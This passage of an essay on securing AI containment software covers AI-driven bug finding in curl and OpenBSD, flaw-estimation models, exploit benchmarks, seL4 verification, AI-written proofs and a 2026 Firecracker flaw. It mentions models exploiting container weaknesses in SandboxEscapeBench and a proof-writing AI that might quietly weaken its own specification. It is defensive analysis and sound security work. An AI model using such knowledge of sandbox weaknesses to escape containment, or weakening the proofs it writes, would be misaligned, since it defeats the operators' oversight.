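The consequence of a flaw also matters. A crash gives the attacker no data and no control of the machine. If the machine is confining an AI system, a crash interrupts the work but does not let the system out, and if the machine stores model weights, a crash does not release them. A crashed monitor is more worrying, unless the AI system stops when its monitor does. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, Carlini and colleagues found a flaw that gave complete control to a remote attacker without an account. In Linux, they found flaws that let an ordinary user take over the machine.

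So the worst published result for OpenBSD was milder than the worst for two systems developed less cautiously. This is what we would expect if OpenBSD's habits work, but it is weak evidence because it compares one flaw with a handful of others, and the searches may not have been equally thorough.

### One flaw in curl, then dozens more

curl has 176,000 lines of C, not counting blank ones, which makes it about three and a half times the size of Firecracker. Its developers have rewritten it heavily: on average, they have written each line about four times. By May 2026 they had published 188 CVEs. During the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE and other companies had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes.

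Mythos Preview then scanned curl. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team had expected a long list of vulnerabilities and got five supposedly confirmed ones. After some hours of checking, the team agreed with one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, nearly all of them real. It contained no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which is remarkable for a C program of curl's size.

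Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. He thought earlier tools had found more bugs because they came first, when there were "many more and easier bugs to find", and that new bugs were slowly getting harder to find. But he added that curl still had bugs left, and more were soon found.

The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in curl's history. AISLE (2026) found six of them, including the oldest security issue anyone has reported in the project, and credits Stenberg's post with prompting the wave of research. According to Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, AISLE's searches had led to 35 published CVEs in about a year by October, more than any other person or group had ever found in curl. Later that month, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that the project was receiving about ten new reports a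 day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for release.

In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

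Forty-one of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real problem, nearly the same as the confirmation rate in Anthropic's May figures. But the program's maintainers judged only 11% of the 45 to be vulnerabilities. They had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the share might have been higher a year earlier. The gap still gives some idea of how much a count of confirmed findings can overstate the danger, at least in a program that many people have already searched.

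### Can a program run out of flaws?

Edera expects that there will always be another flaw, while Clinton expects defenders to find nearly all the flaws that matter. The number of reports about curl kept rising throughout 2026, which fits Edera's view. But Stenberg describes the November findings as theoretical problems that no user had ever run into, which is closer to Clinton's prediction.

The May scan shows why one search is not enough to judge how many flaws remain. A search may find few flaws because few are left, or because the searcher has already found all the ones it can. Comparing two searches is more informative. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two searches find 20 flaws each. If 16 flaws appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, of which the searches have missed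 one. If only two appear in both, the estimated total is 200, of which they have missed 162.

The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. AI searches often break the first assumption. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists duplicates among curl's problems, because several people run the same tools. Two runs of one model will tend to miss the same flaws, so the overlap in their findings makes a program look cleaner than it is. A better model can then find many flaws in code where an older one had stopped finding them. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. When a defender's model stops finding flaws, an attacker with a better model may therefore still find some.

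New code also adds flaws as old ones are repaired. In a simple model, changes to a program add *a* flaws each year, and searchers find and repair a fraction *f* of the flaws present. A program with *S* flaws this year will have (1 − *f*)*S* + *a* next year, and the number eventually settles at *a*/*f*. With six new flaws a year, it settles at 60 if searchers find 10% of the flaws each year, 12 if they find half, and just under 7 if they find 90%. Even if searchers find every flaw present, the program will still have the six added since their last search, unless the developers search new code before they release it.

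That formula doesn't include the program's size. In the long run, the number of flaws left depends on how much the code changes and how thoroughly people search it, so even a large program would eventually run out of flaws if nobody changed it. But size affects both quantities. A program half as large will probably need fewer changes, and the same budget will search it more thoroughly. If it gets half as many new flaws and searchers find twice the share of them, the number left settles at a quarter of the larger program's. Being smaller therefore brings a program closer to running out of flaws, but it will run out only if developers also stop changing it.

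curl doesn't stay still. Its developers use AI tools to review changes before accepting them, and Stenberg admits that they still let some bugs through. In the same week that thirteen vulnerabilities were awaiting release, Stenberg was looking forward to merging new features. OpenSSL's record is similar, since most of the flaws it disclosed in early 2026 had entered the library after the 2014 fork. The rest, like OpenBSD's flaw and the oldest one in curl, show that there was also a large stock of old flaws, which may take years to clear even if no more arrive.

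The model treats all flaws as equally easy to find, so it overestimates what searchers will find, since the remaining flaws are usually harder. It also leaves out how a program's options multiply the work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that there is "an almost infinite number of combinations" of curl's options and protocols, and that AI tools keep trying them. Twenty on/off options can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, but ten in only 1,024, so removing half the options would leave about a thousandth as many combinations to check, even though it might delete very little code. Someone who wants a program that can be searched completely should therefore count its options as well as its lines of code.

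A sandbox component with a few thousand lines of code, very few options and one or two changes a year might reach the point where good searches stop finding anything useful to an attacker. The OpenBSD and curl results don't show whether it would, because both projects are far larger and change far more often.

### Repairs that cannot keep up

Even if every flaw can be found, someone still has to fix it. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. The number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

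In May, Anthropic had good explanations for the low number of fixes. Most of the reports were recent, developers normally get 90 days before details become public, and some had probably released fixes that the company had missed. The first two explanations no longer apply. Even if all 629 fixes known by November had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. Unannounced fixes must account for some of that share, but only a great many of them would lower it much.

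According to Stenberg, the curl team takes hours or days to assess each report, but can usually fix a confirmed problem quickly. At four hours per report, assessing ten reports a day would take five people working full time. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies using one of Anthropic's tools on their own code fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, so delays in fixing open-source code seem to come more from a shortage of people and the need to coordinate with strangers than from the difficulty of the repairs.

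Curl cannot ignore the reports either, because most of them are now accurate, as *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) explains. Since 26 October, curl has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws, and says he sees no way to avoid it.

Publishing a fix starts another race, since it shows attackers where the flaw was and users take time to install it. *ExploitGym* measures something close to the attacker's half of this race. It gives a model a known flaw and tests whether the model can produce a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In May, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*,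 from September, are much higher:

| Model | *ExploitGym* success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

OpenAI tested its own models without the safeguards used in the public versions. Some of these older flaws may also have been in the models' training data, so OpenAI built a separate test from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, which suggests that the newest model's ability does not come from memorized exploits. Progress in exploiting flaws seems better established than Mythos Preview's supposed lead in finding them. Schneier denies that lead, and Stenberg saw no sign of it in curl. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models across many benchmarks, agrees that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploitation.

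A company can't make outside volunteers fix flaws faster, so slow repair is a reason to depend on less of their code, even for someone who doubts that small programs have fewer flaws per line or will ever run out of them. Suppose a company's containment software uses 200 outside components, each with one serious flaw published a year, and each flaw stays open for two weeks. Anthropic reports that developers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, not counting the time users take to install the fix. The company would then have an average of 200 × 14/365, or about 7.7, known and unrepaired flaws at any moment. With 20 components it would have about 0.8. If the flaws arrive independently, the smaller system would have none 46% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the larger one.

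Deleting even harmless code also saves developers the work of checking flaws reported in it. Forty of the 45 reports that curl received in November did not describe vulnerabilities, but someone had to read every one. Node.js's developers also had to examine the OpenSSL flaws that turned out not to affect Node.js.

This argument does not apply to replacing a shared component with a small private one. Many people and AI tools search curl for flaws at no cost to the companies that use it. A private replacement would receive far fewer reports, partly because it would have fewer flaws and partly because nobody outside the company would be looking for them. The company would have to pay for every search itself, and search again whenever a better model came out.

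## seL4: a kernel small enough to prove correct

A formal proof can show that a program has no flaws of the kinds the proof covers, which no amount of searching can do. In 2009, researchers in Sydney published such a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code.

seL4's small size mattered mainly because it made the proof practical. By the earlier estimate from flaw rates, a program of this size still has only a 5% chance of containing no flaws. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, notes in *seL4* that critical vulnerabilities have turned up in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on small kernels.

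### What the kernel leaves out

In Linux, Windows and macOS, the kernel contains file systems, network code and device drivers. All of this code runs in the processor's privileged mode, so a mistake in a driver for a rarely used device can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel moves these jobs into ordinary programs that run without special privileges.

seL4's designers kept out everything that could work outside the kernel. What remains lets programs call and signal each other, sets up their memory and threads, limits their processor time and passes on interrupts from the hardware. Linux had about 26 million lines in 2018, more than 2,000 times as many.

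Moving a driver out of the kernel leaves the driver's flaws in place but reduces what an attacker gains from them. Total code size may stay the same or grow, but the trusted computing base gets much smaller.

seL4 keeps components apart with capabilities. A capability is a token that programs cannot forge and that gives one kind of access to one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program. A network driver might hold capabilities for the network card and for a channel to the program that uses it. An attacker who takes over the driver can then drop or alter packets, but cannot read the disk.

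At startup, the seL4 kernel gives all the free memory to one program, which shares it out. When a program requests a kernel service that needs memory, such as creating a thread, it must supply the memory from its own share. One program therefore cannot block the others by making the kernel run out of memory.

A company could put an AI agent's sandbox on seL4 by running Linux in a virtual machine. The virtual machine monitor (VMM) might still have flaws, but each virtual machine on seL4 has its own VMM, which runs without privileges. According to Heiser, a VMM therefore cannot break the isolation between virtual machines, even if an attacker controls it.

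### From specification to compiled program

The proof starts from a specification, which describes in formal logic what each kernel operation does but not how the kernel carries it out. For example, it might state that deleting a capability removes that one entry and changes nothing else.

The next and largest step is proving functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what the specification allows, for every input and every state the kernel can be in. The specification allows no crashes or writes outside an array, so the proof rules them out.

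A compiler can translate a correct C program into a faulty binary. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. They don't have to trust it, because they use separate tools to prove that the binary has the same meaning the C code had in the earlier proof. A bug in GCC could make this proof fail, but it could not put an undetected error in the binary.

A kernel could correctly implement a bad specification, so the developers' last step was to prove that any system that follows the specification can enforce integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (no program obtains data without permission). The binary does only what the specification allows, so these guarantees apply to it too. A similar proof covers availability.

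Not every version of seL4 has all these proofs. Proofcraft (2026), which maintains the proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. The proofs also cover only one processor core, while a server that runs AI agents may have dozens. Proofcraft is working on a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

### The price of the proof

The first verified version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly or the 1,200 lines of code that start the system. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of C it covered, and people wrote all of it by hand.

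Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the research and new tools. Heiser puts the proof of functional correctness alone at 11 person-years. His *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018) estimates that verification made seL4 two to three times as expensive as a similar kernel with ordinary quality checks.

According to Heiser, the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of its specification's size. Verifying seL4's roughly 8,500 lines took 11 person-years. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a program the size of Firecracker (50,000 lines) would take roughly 380 person-years, and Linux would take about 100 million.

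This is a stronger argument for small programs than the flaw counts in OpenSSL, because halving a program might remove half its flaws but would cut the effort of proving it correct by three-quarters.

Splitting a program into parts also helps. Verifying *k* equal parts separately takes effort proportional to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*, so ten parts would in theory take a tenth of the effort of verifying the whole. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the parts need specifications for how they fit together. seL4 itself is hard to split because its functions depend closely on one another, but the programs that run on it split more easily. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser expects the verification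 of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

Changes also take a lot of work to prove correct. A version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks came out in 2018, but Proofcraft didn't complete the first proof of its correctness until June 2026, and only for RISC-V processors. Slow change has some advantages, as the curl case suggested, but it's less welcome to a company whose product changes every week.

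Users of a minimal kernel also have to build or find everything it leaves out. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and admits that few people know how to design a good system on it. Most of the successful projects so far have had help from seL4's creators or hired several of their graduates. Some of those projects are substantial, including the software in NIO's electric cars.

### Critical flaws in Linux

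*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) estimates how much this design would have helped against real vulnerabilities. It covers all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that the public catalogue had rated critical by late 2017, and considers what an attacker could have done with each if the same function had belonged to an operating system built on seL4. Three had too little information to classify.

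The researchers imagined a flawless application that needs the network, a disk and a display, and judged whether an attacker could still harm it. Two of them rated each vulnerability separately, and the third settled any disagreements.

| Effect of the new design | Vulnerabilities | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
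| Attacker can only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

The first two rows add up to 40%. Leaving out the last row gives the study's headline result, that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical.

The design alone eliminated nearly three times as many vulnerabilities as the proof eliminated on top of it. A typical example was a flaw in a driver for a wireless USB device. In Linux it could give an attacker control of the whole kernel, but on a microkernel it would not affect an application that doesn't use the device. The 12 vulnerabilities that needed a proof were in code for jobs that every kernel has to do, such as managing memory. Any one of them would have let an attacker bypass all the isolation between components.

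Some of the numbers probably understate the benefit for a sandbox. Most of the 43 vulnerabilities in the fourth row let an attacker control the graphics processor and so change what the user sees. In their detailed list, Biggs and colleagues score 27 of the 43 as threats to integrity and availability but not to confidentiality. If all 27 were display-related, an application without a display would have escaped 72 of the 112 vulnerabilities, or 64%. An AI system that uses graphics processors for its calculations might not get this extra protection.

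There are also reasons to discount the results. Heiser had worked on microkernels for about 25 years, and the ratings are judgments about an operating system that nobody had built. The imaginary application was a best case, because it was designed to trust the rest of the system as little as possible. When a reader asked years later why two USB flaws had received different ratings, Heiser could no longer reconstruct the reason. Nearly two-thirds of the 115 vulnerabilities date from 2016 and 2017, and two of the paper's four worked examples concern phones, so the sample may not represent the flaws that matter on a server.

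The study also counts only flaws that Linux had. A new operating system would have its own flaws, and might have more than Linux at first. Most of them would be outside the kernel, though, where the same isolation would contain them. I trust the ranking of the rows more than the percentages.

### Attackers who started inside

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the design on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned helicopter, and used seL4 to separate the software's parts. Red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, then tried to take control. On the helicopter, they started with access to the part that ran the camera, but failed to break out of it and disrupt the flight.

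In 2021, DARPA invited visitors at the hacker conference DEF CON to steal a drone protected by seL4. Heiser reports that nobody compromised it.

The helicopter test is relevant to AI because an AI agent in a sandbox also starts inside one compartment, where it can run any code. But both tests gave a limited number of people a limited amount of time, while an AI search can continue for as long as someone pays for it.

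It is unclear whether anyone has published a search of seL4 like the ones that found flaws in OpenSSL, OpenBSD and curl. The closest evidence is about CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes researchers who used a tool called Csmith to look for errors in compilers automatically. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find translation errors, after about six years of processor time spent looking for them.

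This is what we should expect if the proof is sound, but it is only modest support because Csmith was far less capable than the AI models of 2026. An AI search of seL4 would be more likely to find bugs in the parts without a proof, such as the startup code, the multicore version or the drivers. seL4's developers still test the kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some of its code is correct.

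### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the hardware works as its manual states, but real hardware sometimes doesn't. With Rowhammer, for example, a program can change data in memory it has no permission to use by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. Heiser writes that the proof's guarantees can't be relied on in such cases.

The proof also assumes that the system starts correctly. One of the Linux vulnerabilities that Biggs and colleagues examined was in a phone's touchscreen driver. It let an attacker replace the phone's startup software and take control before the kernel ran, so a verified kernel would not have helped. According to Heiser's 2018 summary, all five of the unaffected vulnerabilities could compromise the machine before the operating system took over. The assumption therefore failed in about 4% of the cases.

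Some devices, such as network cards and graphics processors, can read and write memory directly, without going through the kernel. They can overwrite anything unless another piece of hardware, the IOMMU, limits where they may write. The proof assumes that developers either set up the IOMMU properly or trust the device. This is a larger assumption on an AI server than in a drone, because the server's graphics processors move so much data.

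The confidentiality proof also cannot cover timing leaks, because the formal description of the processor leaves time out. A program can sometimes learn a secret it cannot read by measuring how long an operation takes. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed that ordinary processors leak data this way. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, by Heiser's colleague Sison (2026), lists protection against timing leaks as one of two areas where the kernel's proofs need clearer foundations. The other is the gap between what those proofs establish and what the programs running on the kernel need.

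The proof is still useful. Attackers know which few places to look for weaknesses in seL4, but defenders know them too and can protect them in other ways, such as signing the startup software or keeping secrets and untrusted programs on separate machines.

### Proofs written by AI

Few companies would use verification for their containment software if every small kernel still took 11 person-years, but AI has quickly reduced the effort. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described it as surprisingly good at writing proofs. It could complete many complex steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project.

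Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Within a year, AI systems had written proofs many times longer than seL4's.

| Software | What the proof covers | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first version | The C code follows its specification | 200,000 | 11 person-years |
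| 123 open-source libraries | No crashes or memory errors at 239 entry points | About 180 million | A few weeks |
| Signal's main code library | Named security properties of the messaging protocol | About 6.5 million | Four weeks |

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned the 123 libraries' existing fuzz tests into proofs. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

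Edera and Clinton disagree about whether software ever runs out of flaws. These entry points have run out of this class of flaw, as long as the assumptions hold and nobody changes the code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors. The proofs also don't rule out flaws that let the wrong person in without crashing the program.

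A more ambitious proof covers Signal, a messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind was used to prove, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proof applies to Signal's existing compiled code. It took four weeks, according to AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026).

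At the pace of seL4's original team, 6.5 million lines of proof would have taken about 360 person-years. That comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because proof length is a poor measure of how much is proved and an AI has little need to keep its proofs short. Still, it is hard to believe that people would have done this work in any reasonable time.

Others are applying similar methods to software closer to containment. In October 2026, the security company Zellic announced a proof covering everything a Linux process does while it runs one program on an x86 processor, the kind in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a mixture of AI models and expert guidance. Amazon has used a tool called Verus to prove the correctness of key parts of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which helps keep customers' virtual machines apart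 (Parno, 2026, *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*).

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build software for running language models with machine-checked guarantees. One flaw it hopes to rule out would let one customer see another's data when both use the same graphics processor. ARIA, the British research agency that funds Keystone, says that with this approach "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

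In June 2026, the research organisation RAND set out to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). This was several months before the results on Signal and the 123 libraries, so RAND could not take them into account. RAND's own design for secure data centres already includes formally verified protocols.

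As proofs become easier to produce, the argument for keeping programs small enough to prove gets weaker. Claude could prove something about the 123 libraries without anyone shrinking them first. The size limit is clearly rising, but it still exists. OpenNET gives a typical size of 18,000 machine instructions for each program, with about 600,000 lines of proof. These programs are small compared with Linux, and proving that a program does not crash is much easier than proving that it does everything right.

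### Who checks the specification?

A common objection is that a proof only moves the risk from the program into the specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof guarantees that the program is wrong in the same way. For example, a company might prove that its sandbox contacts only the addresses on a list, but the proof is of little use if one of those addresses forwards messages anywhere.

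Software often has no specification, as Dodds argues in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*. Someone has to write one, and it may be long. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust, more than twice the size of the whole seL4 kernel. An attacker's AI could search those lines for mistakes just as it searches code.

Heiser accepts part of this objection. Nobody can prove that a specification has every property its users expect, because the expectations exist only in people's heads. But seL4's developers could prove specific properties of their specification. If the specification had contained a mistake that let one program overwrite another's memory without permission, the proof of integrity would have failed. People then mainly need to check the definition of integrity, which is much shorter than the specification.

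Ordinary testing can also help check a specification. In the same project as the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. Anthropic then compared it with the standard interpreter on 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for about 850. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases. The proof alone could not have revealed any difference between the formal description and real Python.

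Using AI to write proofs adds a new risk, because the AI might weaken what it has to prove without anyone noticing. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by accepting a proof only if the checker confirms it against a specification that people have approved. People also guide the agent that writes the specification, while the proof-writing agents work on their own.

This reply works best where the goal is easy to state. For example, a sandbox mostly needs its kernel to guarantee that no program reads another's memory without permission. A limit on how much data can leave a machine is also easy to state, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verifying network equipment to enforce one. It also proposes verified logs, guaranteed to be complete and unaltered. But no one knows how to write a specification for a monitor that notices everything suspicious in those logs.

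## Firecracker: a small virtual machine monitor and the flaw found in it in 2026

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor (VMM) that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open source in November 2018. Like seL4's designers, Firecracker's wanted a small, secure program, but they did not set out to prove all of it correct. They left out most of what a VMM usually does, wrote the rest in Rust and put a second sandbox around it.

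Some companies now use Firecracker to confine AI agents. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent sandbox built on it and reports that E2B's cloud sandboxes use it too. Tracekit Box's developers chose Firecracker because they know of no stronger isolation that starts quickly enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

In April 2026, AWS disclosed a serious flaw in Firecracker that Anthropic had reported. Edera's argument that small programs no longer protect anyone rests on this flaw.

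### How Firecracker confines a program

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on servers that AWS manages. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that when AWS started Lambda, it could use containers, which were fast but separated customers poorly, or virtual machines, which separated them well but used more computing power. AWS chose virtual machines, and later wrote Firecracker to reduce the computing power they needed enough that each customer's program could have its own.

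Each program runs in its own small virtual machine, or microVM, so an attacker who takes over that machine's kernel still controls only that microVM. KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, keeps the microVMs separate.

By Edera's count, Firecracker imitates only five devices, including a disk and a network card. AWS left out USB, displays, speakers and microphones because Lambda programs don't need them. It also left out the BIOS, which starts an ordinary PC, and the PCI bus, which a PC uses to find and configure its devices.

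The devices that remain follow virtio, a standard for devices that exist only in software. A VMM that imitates a real network card has to reproduce the registers and quirks that the card's driver relies on, while a virtio driver only needs an agreed place in memory for its requests. One virtio device, vsock, carries messages between guest and host. Tracekit Box's developers liked it because the host can offer the guest only a few chosen channels.

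Firecracker has further protections in case an attacker breaks the VMM. Filters limit which system calls each VMM thread can make to the host kernel, and a companion program called the jailer confines the whole VMM process using ordinary Linux security features. An attacker who escapes the microVM is therefore still confined to something like a tightly restricted container.

The jailer is additional code, and it has had its own vulnerability. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a notice from January, describes a flaw that could let someone overwrite files on the host.

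Firecracker leaves out features that some workloads need. When AWS introduced it, Firecracker had no support for graphics processors or other accelerators, could not give a guest direct access to hardware, and could start only fairly recent Linux kernels built with particular options. These limits would hardly affect an agent that edits code or analyses a spreadsheet, but one that has to train a small model on a graphics processor would need a different sandbox.

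### How it compares with containers, gVisor and QEMU

In 2020, Amazon Science put QEMU at more than 1.4 million lines of code. That is lower than Edera's more recent figure, but still at least 28 times as many lines as Firecracker has.

These counts cover only the VMM. Both programs also depend on KVM and the rest of the host's kernel, which has millions of lines of code. The table shows which parts of each design can receive input from untrusted code.

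| Design | What untrusted code can reach directly | Code that handles its requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Most of the host kernel's system calls | The host kernel, mostly C |
| gVisor | Sentry, which passes on a narrower range of calls | Sentry, in Go, then the host kernel |
| QEMU with KVM | KVM and many kinds of imitation hardware | At least 1.4 million lines, mostly C, plus KVM |
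| Firecracker with KVM | KVM and about five imitation devices | About 50,000 lines, mostly Rust, plus KVM |

A container adds the least code but exposes the most of the host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that in a test called SandboxEscapeBench, capable AI models could find and exploit weaknesses that the test's designers had deliberately put into containers.

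The order of the middle rows is less obvious. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor below Kata Containers, which runs each container in its own light virtual machine, because the host's operating system still handles some of the calls with gVisor. But Kata lets its operator choose the VMM, and Edera notes that the default is often QEMU, which may run with full administrator rights on the host. Firecracker is a much smaller VMM with far fewer rights, so knowing that a sandbox runs in a virtual machine is of little use without knowing which VMM it uses.

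These rankings come mostly from reasoning about designs. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of AI agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) studied containers, gVisor and Firecracker together, but years before anyone needed to confine an AI agent.

### CVE-2026-5747

The method a guest uses to find and set up a virtio device is called a transport. Firecracker's default transport, MMIO, uses a few reserved memory addresses. The original design had no PCI bus, but version 1.13.0 added PCI as a second transport, which operators have to switch on, according to Firecracker's release notes.

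The flaw was in the PCI transport. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published on 7 April, someone with administrator rights inside a microVM could use it to crash the VMM or possibly run code on the host. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings (a snapshot is a saved copy of a running virtual machine). AWS released fixed versions and said the flaw did not affect its own services.

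MITRE's public catalogue entry, *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026), rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.7 on a newer one. It also rates an attack as complex. The day after disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw.

Some of these conditions protect an AI sandbox better than others. Requiring administrator rights in the guest does little, because agents often have those rights so that they can install software. The guest kernel is easier to control, since the operator normally supplies it. Snapshots are harder to avoid, because agent platforms have good reasons to use them, to start sandboxes quickly and to undo an agent's mistakes. Rashidi describes a research system that saves and restores an agent's state within a few milliseconds. AWS's notice does not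 list the risky snapshot settings, so an operator who used both PCI and snapshots could not easily rule out the worst case without updating.

A crash is more likely and would do much less harm. Each microVM has its own VMM, so an attacker who crashed it would mainly destroy their own sandbox.

As a workaround, operators who could not update immediately could return to the default transport. AWS warned that this could reduce the rate of data transfer in and out of the microVM and increase delays, but gave no figures.

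### A flaw in a small program or a flaw in an added feature?

Edera emphasises that a skilled team wrote Firecracker in a memory-safe language, that it had been audited and put through automated testing, and that it had run an enormous number of customers' programs. It still had a serious flaw. The flaw rates measured in OpenSSL and Wireshark had already given little reason to expect 50,000 lines of careful Rust to contain none.

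But the flaw was in a feature that the original designers had deliberately left out. Operators who kept the default did not have to do anything, because the guest could not reach the code even though it was on their machines, much as with the OpenSSL functions that Node.js never calls. On this reading, Firecracker was safe while it stayed simple, and the flaw came with a later change meant to make it faster.

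The simplicity of Firecracker's default MMIO transport may have had little to do with why the flaw didn't affect it. According to Firecracker's release notes, the fix made the PCI transport enforce the correct order of set-up steps, "matching the existing MMIO transport behavior". The default was therefore unaffected because it already had the necessary checks. The developers had written code for the same job twice and included the checks only once. This duplication is also a form of complexity, though a line count would barely reflect it.

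The flaw may also have occurred because the code was new. It arrived in the first version with PCI support, and new code tends to have more flaws than old code. One flaw isn't enough evidence to separate the effects of age, duplication and optional features, but all three give operators a reason to leave new optional features off unless the sandbox needs them.

The same release also fixed a flaw unrelated to PCI, in the device that supplies random numbers. A guest could use it to make Firecracker take up too much of the host's memory. Judging by the list of functions in Firecracker's documentation, this device is also optional. Neither case shows a serious flaw in the smallest useful configuration, but two cases are very few, and nobody seems to have published how thoroughly Anthropic searched the rest of the program.

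Firecracker has continued to grow since then. Version 1.16.0 includes early support for adding and removing PCI devices while a microVM is running, according to its release notes. Some users presumably need this feature, but it gives developers more states to check in the part of the program where a serious flaw had just been found. Like LibreSSL, Firecracker will stay small only if its developers keep refusing features.

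### Why a VMM in Rust still needs unsafe code

On the day that AWS disclosed the Firecracker flaw, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a memory error in a VMM written in a memory-safe language. They withheld the product's name because its developers had not yet released a fix. Without the name, this report can't be counted as a second case independent of the Firecracker flaw. The error let a malicious guest write into the memory of the VMM's process on the host. Carlini and colleagues considered it easy to turn this into a crash, but the model failed to build a working exploit. Later models are much better at building exploits, so this failure is only mildly reassuring.

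The error was in unsafe code. Carlini and colleagues argue that most programs need little or no unsafe code, but that a VMM cannot avoid it because code that works with hardware must eventually use raw memory addresses.

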